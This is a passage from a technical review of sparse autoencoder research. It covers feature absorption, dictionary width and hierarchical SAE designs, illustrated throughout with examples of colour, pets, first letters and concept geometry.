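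This proof makes a different assumption about strength from the absorption proof of Chanin and colleagues, which it seems to contradict. Chanin and colleagues fix both strengths at 1, whereas Peng and colleagues allow a child to be stronger than its parent. If colour's strength p and red's strength q are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the earlier condition for absorption, p ≥ δq, fails on a fraction δ/2 of red texts, so full absorption would spoil the reconstruction of half of them. Absorption also has no benefit when k = K, because the loss does not penalise activity and there is room for both features. Neither proof shows which assumption is closer to the truth for colour in a given model, which is an empirical question.

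Colour fits the theorem imperfectly in other ways. The theorem excludes texts that have two children of the same parent, such as one about a red and blue flag. It also excludes texts that have the parent but none of its children, which may be true of one about choosing a colour. Peng and colleagues note that the result extends to more than two children, but C in their proof grows at least in proportion to 1/κ. If one child is as rare as mauve, the guarantee requires a much larger dictionary.

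It is also hard to check the proof's premise that the loss is nearly optimal. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 SAEs fitted to artificial data with nested features. None recovered the full dictionary, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. An SAE with a very low error may therefore still have the wrong features. This does not refute the theorem, because the best possible loss is zero when a dictionary is wide enough for perfect reconstruction, and no positive loss, however small, is within a constant factor of zero.

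### Pets, cats and dogs

Peng and colleagues use a small example to show how a parent can be present, then lost, then present again. Let *pet*, *cat* and *dog* be perpendicular directions of length 1. A text about a cat has the activation vector pet + cat, a text about a dog has pet + dog, and the two kinds of text are equally common. The best dictionary depends on how many features it can devote to this family:

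| Features | Directions | On a cat text | On a dog text | Is one feature active on all pets? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2·pet + cat + dog)/√6 | active at 1.22 | active at 1.22 | yes |
| 2 | (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2 | first active at 1.41 | second active at 1.41 | no |
| 3 | pet, cat and dog | pet and cat active at 1 | pet and dog active at 1 | yes |

A dictionary with one feature reconstructs every text as pet + ½cat + ½dog. The pet component is correct, but the species components are wrong, which gives a squared error of ½. The feature's direction mixes pet, cat and dog, but its activations are those of a pet feature.

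A dictionary with two features can reconstruct both kinds of text exactly by using the composed directions, with one feature active at a time. If its two features were pet and cat instead, it would have a squared error of 1 on every dog text. So the pet feature disappears, although its direction is still part of both composed features. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules.

With three features, each atom can have its own, but this example doesn't require it, because the two composed features already reconstruct everything with fewer active features per text. A separate pet feature becomes useful when strengths vary. For example, a feature that always adds equal amounts of pet and cat cannot reproduce a text with pet at 0.9 and cat at 0.3. The cat texts then spread over one plane and the dog texts over another. Three features, with two active at a time, can cover both planes only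 if one of them lies on the line where the planes meet, which is the pet direction.

Sparsity also matters in the two-feature case. With all strengths at 1, the directions (pet + cat)/√2 and (dog − cat)/√2 also reconstruct both texts exactly, and the first is active on every pet. But this dictionary needs two active features on a dog text, so it is ruled out if only one may be active. A k that is too low can thus lose the parent feature even when a dictionary of the same width could have kept it. Peng and colleagues name setting k too low as a second cause of splitting.

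With a fourth feature, the dictionary in this example could replace the pet direction with two near-copies, one active with cat and the other with dog. It would do just as well, but no single feature would cover all pets. The theorem excludes this case because it requires the learned dictionary also to satisfy lower restricted isometry, which four directions in a three-dimensional space cannot do. The loss function in their SAEs has no term that enforces this condition, so a dictionary wide enough to recover a broad feature could perhaps lose it again at a greater width.

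### Tests on words, cities and species

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from 13 datasets, mainly questions, answers and encyclopedia passages. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, doubling at each step. They set k to 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 features, 64 for the next three sizes and 128 for the largest two.

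An embedding has to summarise a whole passage, so it may well give more weight to broad topics than do the token activations that Chanin and colleagues and most other SAE researchers study. The authors call tests on the internal activations of language models a natural next step.

They then measured how well single features matched the categories of three hierarchies:

- **Word prefixes.** The 200,000 most frequent English words, each embedded alone, gave 26 one-letter and 216 two-letter categories.
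- **Geography.** A list of 69,182 cities gave six continents and 87 countries.
- **Species.** A list of 123,495 species, under their scientific and common names, gave 499 categories at six levels from kingdom to genus.

Peng and colleagues chose features and thresholds on one half of the data and computed the F1 scores on the other. They split the third hierarchy by species, so that a feature could not score well merely by matching scientific names from the first half.

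At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 generally rose with dictionary width and peaked at 65,536 or 131,072 features. The number of parent and child pairs in which each concept had its own well-matched feature also increased. F1 for continents and kingdoms did not end lower than it began, which is evidence against the view that larger dictionaries permanently replace broad features with narrow ones.

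However, these averages are consistent with many individual failures. The count of pairs treats a category as recovered if its F1 is above 0.6. A feature with perfect precision reaches that level with a recall of 0.43, so a broad feature could miss more than half of its cases and its category would still count as recovered.

The geography result shows that one dictionary can hold features for both continents and countries, but not that both are active on the same text, as the any-colour and red features should be. Peng and colleagues embedded each city in a question, either "what country is [city] in" or "what continent is [city] in", because no dictionary detected continents reliably without the question. They tested the parent (continent) on the continent questions and the children (countries) on the country questions.

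### The prefix "a"

The clearest example of a parent feature that disappears in one dictionary and returns in a larger one is the feature for words that begin with "a". The table gives the recall on test words of the best single feature for "a" at three dictionary widths. The last row is for the "ab" feature in the dictionary of middle width.

| Width | k | Feature | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
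| 512 | 32 | best for "a" | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.877 | 0.993 |
| 2,048 | 32 | best for "a" | 1.000 | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.388 |
| 131,072 | 128 | best for "a" | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.980 |
| 2,048 | 32 | best for "ab" | 0.000 | 0.873 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

The test set has 339 words that begin with "ab". The "a" feature catches 326 of them at width 512, 80 at width 2,048 and 322 at width 131,072. The middle dictionary is closer to absorption than to a clean split. Its "a" feature still catches all 70 words that begin with "ah", but separate features catch most of the words in the three larger groups instead.

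The feature directions are consistent with this account. Peng and colleagues expressed the features of smaller dictionaries as sums of features from the largest one. The "ab" feature at width 2,048 is roughly 0.85 of the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 of its "a" direction, much like the composed features for cats and dogs. This method treats the largest dictionary's features as atoms, which makes them pure by construction, so the sums cannot show that they are atoms. Comparing the features for different "a" prefixes with one another avoids this circularity. If these features all contain a share of the same parent direction, they should be similar. Their median cosine similarity was 0.144 at width 32,768 and 0.008 at width 131,072, which suggests that at the larger width they no longer contained much of the parent direction.

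Chanin and colleagues also studied first letters, and found that absorption rates rose with width. Shi and colleagues give the highest mean rates in that work as about 0.35, and note that the measure depends on thresholds set by hand and has no estimate of false positives. These results are not directly comparable with those of the embedding experiment, because they come from token activations inside a language model rather than embeddings of single words. But the widths overlap, so a large number of features is evidently not enough by itself for broad features to return. In the embedding experiment, k also quadrupled between the middle dictionary and the largest, and when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest, the dip disappeared. Growth in width may therefore explain less of the recovery than it appears to in the table.

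### Features that persist as dictionaries grow

If small dictionaries learn the most common atoms, their features should reappear in every larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues matched features one to one by direction, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6% of features for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. When they compared activations instead, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

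Part of the shortfall is due to chance. When the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 features was trained again from a different random start, only 87.0% of the new version's directions had a match in the first. At 32,768 features the proportion was 54.5%, so nearly half of the directions in a dictionary of that size depend on the random start.

The theory also predicts that the more common features should be the ones that persist. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 features, a persistent feature was active on more texts than a non-persistent one in about 80% to 92% of comparisons. Prevalence in the training data matters too, since SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. A concept that is frequent in one collection and rare in another might have a feature only in the dictionary trained on the first.

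For broad concepts, though, a persistent direction is limited evidence that the feature has returned. The feature that catches only 80 of the 339 "ab" words has nearly the same direction as the feature that catches 322, so an auditor who relied on cosine similarity would count them as a match and miss the difference in coverage. Peng and colleagues likewise found in their simulations that when k is far too low, directions can persist while activation patterns do not.

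How often features are active is more relevant. Larger dictionaries had about as many widely active features as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. By comparison, k-means clusters of the same texts shrank as their number increased. This comparison somewhat favours the SAEs, because k-means puts every text in exactly one cluster, so the average cluster must shrink as clusters are added. Still, the counts are hard to reconcile with a dictionary that only becomes more specific as it grows.

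### Hierarchies of food and music

The tests so far began with labelled categories. Peng and colleagues also searched the largest Gemini dictionary for hierarchies without using labels. They counted two features as parent and child if the parent was active on at least 70% of the texts where the child was active, with an allowance for sampling error, and the child was active on at most half of the parent's texts. After they removed links that skipped a level, 114,762 pairs remained.

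Two trees of 33 features each illustrate the result. In one, a feature for food has features for cheese, potatoes, sausages and fast food beneath it, and the potato feature has features for mashed potatoes and hash browns beneath it. In the other, a feature for music has one for jazz beneath it, and the jazz feature has one for John Coltrane. A single dictionary can thus contain a general feature and two levels of narrower ones, all active on overlapping texts. If the colour feature behaved like the food feature, it would be active alongside the features for red and blue.

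The food feature is active on most texts about cheese or potatoes, as an any-food feature should be. Its strongest examples, however, are titles that contain the word "food", such as "Food Race" and "Food in England". A person naming the feature from these titles might take it for a food-topic feature, the counterpart of the colour-topic feature.

However, a parent feature that does not activate on a quarter of a child's texts can still meet the 70% rule, so the trees do not rule out partial absorption. The branches were chosen by reading through example texts, and a language model wrote the labels. The trees therefore show that such hierarchies exist in this dictionary, but not how many broad concepts have one. Colour is not among the illustrated cases or the labelled hierarchies. The paper's one colour experiment, on hexadecimal colour codes, concerns the shape that several features form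 together.

The work is a preprint, though the ICML conference lists an abstract of what appears to be an earlier version, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*. The final forms of the theorems were proved with AI and come with versions for the proof checker Lean. Errors in the derivations are therefore less of a concern than the assumptions, above all the assumption that k equals the true number of active atoms, which nobody knows for a real model.

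## The view that dictionaries must be built for hierarchy

Peng and colleagues expect a colour feature to return once a dictionary is wide enough and k is right. Other researchers attribute its absence to the standard training loss, which scores a dictionary only as a whole and does not reward a broad feature for being useful on its own. They change the loss or the architecture so that a broad feature and its narrower ones can be active together. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) argue that a simple change to training can greatly reduce splitting and absorption, which they do not consider fundamental limits of SAEs.

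### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Their design, the Matryoshka SAE, takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. It puts the features in a fixed order and sets several sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last of which is the full width. For each size, the first mᵢ features must reconstruct the input without the others:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖² + α·(dead-feature term)

Here x̂ᵢ is the offset b plus the contributions of the first mᵢ features, and the last term revives features that have stopped activating. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used dictionary sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features therefore contribute to all five reconstructions, while those after the first 30,720 contribute only to the last. Because the smallest dictionary has only 2,048 features, it reduces its error most with features that help on many tokens, which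 favours a feature for colour over one for mauve.

The nested loss also penalises absorption. In the dictionaries from Chanin and colleagues' proof, the colour feature has an activation of 1 − δ on a red text c + r, and the full reconstruction is perfect for any δ. Suppose colour belongs to the smallest dictionary and red joins at a later size. The smallest dictionary can only produce (1 − δ)c, so its squared error is 1 + δ², which is 1 if the colour feature is fully active and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption would still reduce an L1 penalty with weight λ by λδ. But the total loss is now lowest at δ = λ/2 instead of δ = 1, so absorption is slight if λ is small.

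This protection requires colour to join at a smaller dictionary size than red. If they join at the same size, no smaller dictionary has colour without red, and the old incentive for absorption returns. If red joins first, the smaller dictionary has an error of (1 − δ)² on red texts, which is lowest with full absorption. This should be unusual because a parent is always at least as common as its child, but a parent might join too late if its direction is faint and its child's is strong. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random for each batch, so a boundary could fall between any two features. The fixed sizes did slightly better on their measures.

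An early feature may activate on the right inputs but still have an impure direction. In the pets example from the previous section, the best single feature for pets also contained the cat and dog directions. If the smallest dictionary has room for only that feature, a later cat feature has to point along cat − dog to correct it. Researchers call this distortion feature hedging.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on an artificial hierarchy of features. A standard SAE's parent features stopped activating when their child features were active, while the Matryoshka SAE's did not. The Matryoshka SAE also had a mechanism that adjusted its sparsity towards the true average of 1.23 active features, an average that is unknown for real models.

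They then trained ordinary SAEs of several widths on a small language model trained on children's stories. The SAE with 300 features had a feature for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a Lily feature and a female-words feature that still responded to "Lily".

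On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, against 0.49 for a batch TopK SAE of the same width, both at an average L0 of 40. It needed one feature per letter on average, while the batch TopK SAE needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. These drawbacks are small compared with a tenfold drop in absorption, at least for first letters. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee that the same features recur across training runs or sparsity levels, so a colour feature in one Matryoshka SAE could be missing from another.

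### One dictionary at several levels of sparsity

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the sparsity instead of the width. All features are available at every level, but the encoder keeps only the k₁ largest activations, then the k₂ largest, and so on, with k doubling each time. If x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction with kᵢ active features, the loss is

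loss = α₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + α₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + αₕ‖x − x̂ₕ‖²

The weights αᵢ are either all equal or larger for small k. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect the few features kept at a small k to capture coarse concepts and the rest to add detail.

This does not obviously protect a colour feature. If only one feature may be active, a composed feature along c + r reconstructs a red input perfectly, while a colour feature leaves an error of 1. The help more likely comes from values of k large enough that colour can stay active alongside red without displacing another feature. If so, a low smallest k brings back the pressure towards composed features.

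They tested the SAEs on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. With 6,144 features, the version that gives more weight to small k left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% for a TopK SAE with k = 256. But it also had more features active per image (about 17%, compared with 10% for the TopK SAE), which may account for part of the gain.

One test for a hierarchy was to reconstruct images from a growing number of features, starting with the most active. The nested version kept improving as features were added, whereas TopK SAEs trained with k of 32 or 64 levelled off soon after k features. This shows that the weaker features add useful detail, but a feature for red could add detail without having a colour feature above it in a hierarchy. The main drawback of the nested version is the extra computation, since training needs a separate decoder pass for each k.

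### Tying a child to its parent

Neither kind of Matryoshka SAE records which feature is the parent of which. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build these links in. Their H-SAE has a TopK dictionary of broad features at the top level, each with a small SAE of its own for narrower features:

x̂ = Σ [zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ·SAEⱼ(Vⱼx)], summed over the k active top-level features j

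The first term is the ordinary contribution of top-level feature j. In the second, the matrix Vⱼ maps the input into a space of a few dimensions, a small SAE picks the single best child there, and Uⱼ maps the result back. This follows a geometric account, covered in the next section, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The loss adds 0.1 times the error of the top level alone, so the broad features must be useful by themselves, much like the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE.

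If colour were a top-level feature with red as its child, red could be active only when colour was, so it could never keep colour from activating. Another top-level feature still could, such as one for red wine whose direction included both colour and red. The design also assumes that a parent's children exclude one another, so for a text about a red and blue flag, only one of colour's child features, red or blue, would be active.

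Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, collected on Wikipedia articles in several languages. They report that H-SAEs with 16 or 64 children per parent had better reconstruction than a standard TopK SAE at every size they tried. The hierarchy added very little computation because only the children of active parents run. In their main example, a top-level feature responds to marriage in several languages, including the Hindi "shaadi", and has children for divorce, engagement and marriage. Divorce is related to marriage but is not a kind of marriage, so this parent behaves like the colour-topic feature from the opening section. A "colour" feature with children for paint and eyesight would fit the design equally well.

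An H-SAE fixes which children belong to which parent before training. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) lets the links change. Its features lie in two or four layers, and each has a parent in an earlier layer or attaches directly to the root. A feature's activation counts only if its parent is active. Training uses the nested loss, with one reconstruction from the first layer, one from the first two, and so on.

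At regular intervals, the training procedure moves dead children to the parents with the highest scores. A parent's score is the total loss on all inputs where it is active, divided by its number of children. A parent with a total loss of 12 and three children scores 4, so it would receive a new child before a parent that scores 2. In a test on a four-layer tree, almost no features were dead with this step, compared with 8% of the third layer without it.

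Cao and colleagues also question the usual way of finding parents and children, which is to check that the supposed parent is active whenever the child is. A feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", passed this check as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words. Another feature, which was active on 20% of all tokens and had no apparent meaning, passed as the parent of many others. Peng and colleagues used a similar rule to find their food and music trees, although the labels in those trees look sensible.

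Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on directions. They train a linear probe to detect when the child is active, and they require the decoder columns of both the child and the parent to be similar to the probe's weights. The time feature failed this test as a parent of the political feature.

They compared designs on GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features and an L0 between 32 and 80. By their criterion, the Tree SAE contained many more genuine pairs than the alternatives. It roughly matched the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, and it reconstructed the activations better than the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. However, they report that it had many dead features compared with other SAEs, despite the reallocation. Its advantage in genuine pairs also calls for some caution, because its loss encourages the property that the criterion measures, although some linked pairs still fail the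 criterion.

### Choosing features one at a time

The encoders described so far compute all activations at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects features one by one. It finds the feature whose direction best matches the input, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. It stops after T steps or when the remainder is small enough. If the colour feature is selected first, the red feature only has to account for what remains, which should let a parent and child represent different parts of the input.

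Cao and colleagues report that the method recovered an artificial hierarchy that neither a standard SAE nor a Matryoshka SAE could fully reconstruct. The features in this hierarchy were correlated within and between levels. On GPT-2 small, the method reconstructed activations better than all the other designs but did significantly worse than a plain TopK SAE on absorption and splitting.

The selection rule suggests a reason. On a red input c + r, the features for colour and red each have an inner product of 1 with the input, while a composed feature along (c + r)/√2 has an inner product of 1.41. If the dictionary contains the composed feature, the algorithm picks it first, it accounts for the whole input, and the colour feature does not activate. Subtracting each selected feature's contribution prevents two features from representing the same part of an input, but one feature can still represent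 both concepts.

### Six designs on the same images

Each of these groups chose its own data and its own measure of success. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, instead drew up requirements that any hierarchy of broad and narrow features should meet and applied them to all the designs. For colour and its children, the requirements come to this:

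| Requirement | What it means for colour |
| --- | --- |
| Interpretability | People can name what each feature's inputs have in common |
| Abstractness | Inputs that activate red resemble one another more than those that activate colour |
| Sibling similarity | Inputs for red, blue and green resemble one another |
| Activation implication | Colour is active whenever red is |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, colour is usually at least as strong as red |
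| Frequent refinement | When colour is active, at least one of its children usually is too |
| Conditional correlation | Colour tends to be stronger when its strongest child is stronger |

Grandien and colleagues score all of these without human labels, using the image encoder's own embeddings to measure how similar two images are. As a check, they applied the abstractness score to the known hierarchy of ImageNet categories, and it ordered parent and child correctly in 94% of pairs.

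The comparison covers a plain TopK SAE, both kinds of Matryoshka SAE, the H-SAE, the matching-pursuit SAE and the EWG-SAE, which puts features into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. It does not include the Tree SAE. Each dictionary has about 6,144 features, and the tests keep the 64 most active for each input. The SAEs were trained on embeddings from CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned from images without captions) and Gemma-4 E2B (a language model that accepts images).

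Only the H-SAE comes with a hierarchy. For the others, Grandien and colleagues built one with a method from *CFM* (2026), by Wittenmayer and colleagues. The method draws a link from one feature to another if the first is active on at least 90% of the second's inputs, giving more weight to inputs with a strong activation. They then removed features with very few inputs, features with implausibly many children, and very small trees. They also deleted direct links that skipped a level, such as a link from colour to scarlet when colour already led to red and red to scarlet.

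Every link satisfies activation implication almost by definition because of the 90% threshold. A colour feature that did not activate on most red images would have no link to red. Severe absorption therefore makes the hierarchy smaller without lowering its scores, so its size matters when interpreting the other results. The table gives averages over three training runs for CLIP, with the share of variance each SAE failed to reconstruct.

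| Design | Features in hierarchy | Parents | Features at level 3 or deeper | Variance unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 | 11.0% |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 99 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 | 11.5% |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.1% |

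Many features in the plain TopK SAE fit into sensible groups, although it was not trained to form a hierarchy. A third of its dictionary is in the hierarchy, with good scores for abstractness and sibling similarity. Its activations are less orderly, since children are seldom active with their parents and the activation strengths of parents and children are only weakly related.

Most of the hierarchies have only two levels. Grandien and colleagues describe nested sparsity as the one exception, though the TopK SAE also has a few dozen features at a third level. Nested sparsity also scored well on frequent refinement. Its deeper levels are less impressive than their size suggests, because abstractness differs clearly only between the first level and the second. For about 1,700 of its features, more than half of the inputs that activate either the feature or a sibling activate both. Some of the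 depth may therefore consist of near-duplicates.

Nested widths did less well here than on the first-letter test. They improved the co-activation scores somewhat, but most of the features in the hierarchy were broad, with no clear order between parent and child. The settings may partly explain this. The smallest dictionary had only 96 features, with 64 active on each image, so broad features could make up most of those 64. The smallest dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs had 2,048 features.

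The H-SAE's architecture ensures that children are always active with their parents, but this evidently does not make them narrower versions of their parents, and the hierarchy has little meaning. In nearly every pair, the child was less specific than its parent. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while the images for its children had no clear connection to either room or to one another. The H-SAE also did not show the improvement in reconstruction that Muchane and colleagues saw on text. On DINOv2, it left 26.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 20.3% for the TopK SAE.

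Matching pursuit had by far the best reconstruction on CLIP but produced no hierarchy. After it subtracts one feature's contribution, little remains for another feature with a similar direction, so parents and children are rarely active together. When Grandien and colleagues used a different similarity measure to build the hierarchy, they got a graph of about 500 features, but its children were almost always broader than their parents.

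These results are about images, and CLIP and DINOv2 each compress a whole image into one vector. But the main trends were the same for all three encoders, which suggests that the trends come more from the SAE designs than from the embeddings.

### When a strong child weakens its parent

Chanin and colleagues described what Grandien and colleagues call hard absorption. Grandien and colleagues also identify a soft form, in which parent and child are both active but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. The identity from the section on sparsity shows how this can happen. If colour has strength p, red has strength q, and the red feature has taken over a share δ of the colour direction, then the colour feature's activation is p − δq.

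Suppose that p is always 1 and δ is 0.5. On an image where red has strength 0.4, the colour feature's activation is 0.8. At a red strength of 1.2 it is 0.4, and at 2 it reaches zero, where soft absorption becomes hard absorption in this example. A tester who counts colour as present when the activation is above 0.5 would detect it on the faintly red image and miss it on the two strongly red ones.

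On CLIP, every design with a hierarchy had many parents whose activation fell as that of their strongest child rose, although the average correlation was positive in each design. Both Matryoshka designs did better than the plain TopK SAE on co-activation overall. Grandien and colleagues suggest relaxing the sparsity constraint, since an SAE with more active features and consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent activations.

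A weak positive correlation is not good evidence of soft absorption, because colour and red could vary in strength independently. Activation dominance is even harder to interpret, because it treats an activation as the amount of evidence for a concept, so that strong evidence for red should be at least as strong for colour. In the weighted sum that SAEs try to recover, an activation is the length of one component, and the red component can be longer than the colour component. Peng and colleagues' theorem for parents and children explicitly allows this. A stronger child can also be reasonable when activations do measure evidence, as in Grandien and colleagues' example of a model that is more certain that an image shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. A negative correlation is better evidence of soft absorption, because neither independent variation nor a stronger child predicts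 one.

### Birds, angels and pools

A broad feature that is active on all its children may still not match a category that people would choose. In the nested-sparsity SAE for CLIP, one feature covers many kinds of bird, with chickens as a narrower group that divides further into roosters, hens and eggs. The same broad feature also covers angels. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to wings and feathers, which would make the feature something like "winged and feathered things", a category that is visible in the images but is not a biological one.

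Another broad feature has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it. A billiard table looks nothing like a swimming pool, but captions use the word "pool" for both. CLIP learned to place images near their captions, so the shared word probably led it to place the two kinds of image near each other, and the SAE then found one feature for both. This feature reflects English vocabulary as CLIP encodes it, and a person who saw only its swimming pools would name it too narrowly. One way to test this explanation would be to compare the feature with a dictionary for DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

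The sibling-similarity score is unlikely to expose such a group because it compares images by their CLIP embeddings. If the captions have brought the embeddings of pools and billiard tables close together, the images will score as similar. Colour words could cause the same problem, since "orange" is also a fruit and "rose" a flower. A feature for orange in CLIP could respond to a peeled, nearly white segment of the fruit because of its name, and a person would have to look at the image to notice that the colour is absent.

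## The view that colour is not a single direction

The work described so far mostly assumes that the network has a direction for colour, and tests whether a dictionary finds it. Some researchers doubt that networks store every concept as a single direction. If a model arranges hues in a ring, for example, each entry in a dictionary of single directions can describe only part of the ring, whatever the dictionary's width and sparsity.

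### One vector for colour, a triangle for its values

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from the requirement that adding the direction for "animal" to a model's final-layer activations should make animal words more likely to come next without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. A direction that changed those odds would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". They prove that, with a suitable choice of origin, a direction that meets this requirement has the same inner product with every animal word and an inner product of zero with every other word. The shared value for animal words gives the direction a length, so it makes sense to add and subtract the vectors of different concepts.

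It follows that a parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between a child's vector and its own, and to the difference between any two children. A concept with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one value's vector at each corner. With three colours in three dimensions, the vectors could be

red = (3, 0, 0), blue = (0, 3, 0), green = (0, 0, 3), colour = (1, 1, 1)

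Each of the three colours has an inner product of 3 with the colour vector. The differences red − colour = (2, −1, −1) and red − blue = (3, −3, 0) are perpendicular to the colour vector. The three colours form a triangle, and the colour vector ends at its centre. The point (2, 1, 0), a third of the way from red to blue, also has an inner product of 3 with the colour vector, so it is as much a colour as red but has a different hue.

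Park and colleagues give the any-colour concept a single vector. Representing the choice among colours takes more than one direction. A single axis could give red, blue and green different values, but it would have to place one of them between the other two.

An SAE could still leave out the colour vector, since features along red, blue and green reconstruct each colour with one active feature instead of two. Yet a linear probe with weights (1, 1, 1) would detect all three colours perfectly. The colour vector is a third of the sum of the other three, and the postulate of Peng and colleagues does not allow small sets of atoms to be linearly dependent. In this geometry, colour could therefore not be an atom alongside red, blue and green, and their theory would give no reason to expect a colour feature to return. But a real model has thousands of dimensions, so the four vectors may well be independent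 there, as they were in the pets example.

Park and colleagues expect SAEs to have trouble separating "animal", "mammal" and "bird", because their directions are so similar. In the sketch above, red and colour have a cosine similarity of 0.58. They recommend describing activations with the parent's vector and the difference between each child's vector and the parent's, which is the idea behind the H-SAE.

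Tests of the theory on Gemma-2B used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category's vector was estimated from 70% of its words. The remaining words had roughly the predicted inner product with that vector, and random words had an inner product near zero. Adding the "animal" vector minus the "plant" vector raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06 on average, though the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.2.

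The evidence that parents are perpendicular to these differences is more disputed, because almost any two vectors are nearly perpendicular in such a high-dimensional space. Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category and found that the cosine similarity between the random category's vector and the child's difference from it was far from zero. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this result was inevitable. If a child's vector is nearly perpendicular to a random vector r, the inner product of (child − r) with r is about −‖r‖². For vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity is then about −0.71. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, claims that the same perpendicular directions and polytopes occur practically everywhere, even where they should not.

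Another control in the original paper is more convincing. Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, so that each category kept its word list but lost its meaning. The shuffled categories still gave perpendicular vectors at first, because a parent category's list contains its child's. But when they drew a separate 70% of the words for each category, the real vectors stayed perpendicular, while the shuffled ones had a cosine similarity of about −0.2. The result therefore seems to depend partly on the words' meanings. However, the method works only at the final layer, and most SAEs are trained on earlier ones.

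*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) defines concepts as regions of the activation space, with no parent vector for a category. The final layer divides this space into one region for each token in the vocabulary. The paper defines a concept such as "dog" as one region and a category such as "pet" as the union of its members' regions. If colour is such a union, its boundary need not be flat, so a linear probe might fail to detect it even though the model handles every colour correctly.

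### Hues in a ring

A triangle suits a concept with a few separate values, but hue varies continuously, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. *Capsule Lens* (2026) notes that Engels and colleagues had already found circular arrangements for days of the week and months of the year.

A circle of hues needs two dimensions. If the hue at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), then the hues at 90° and 270° both have a first coordinate of 0, although they are opposites. Projecting the circle onto any other single axis also gives pairs of different hues the same value.

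Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the linear representation hypothesis to such cases. They treat an activation vector as a sum of a few points, each from a different concept manifold. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this is the ordinary weighted sum of directions. In general, they write a point on a manifold as

m(θ) = γ(θ)V + b

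where V contains the axes of a small subspace, γ(θ) is the position within it, and b is a fixed offset. For colour, θ would be the hue.

The offset b is the same for every hue, so if it is not zero, all colour texts share it, and it can serve as an any-colour direction, much like the colour vector in the triangle. A ring of hues is therefore compatible with a single direction for colour in general, though it counts against a single direction for hue.

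### What a sparse autoencoder does with a ring

Bhalla and colleagues say an SAE *captures* a manifold if one small, fixed group of features reconstructs every point on it. The group can have at most as many features as the manifold's subspace has dimensions, so at most two for a flat ring of hues. Those two features would act as coordinates that together describe every hue, so neither would be specific to red or blue.

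Capture provably follows if some group of features spans exactly the right subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and the cosine similarity between any two features in the dictionary stays below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of dimensions of the subspace. The limit is 1/3 for a ring and 1/5 for a shape in three dimensions. A dictionary with features for both red and scarlet could easily exceed it.

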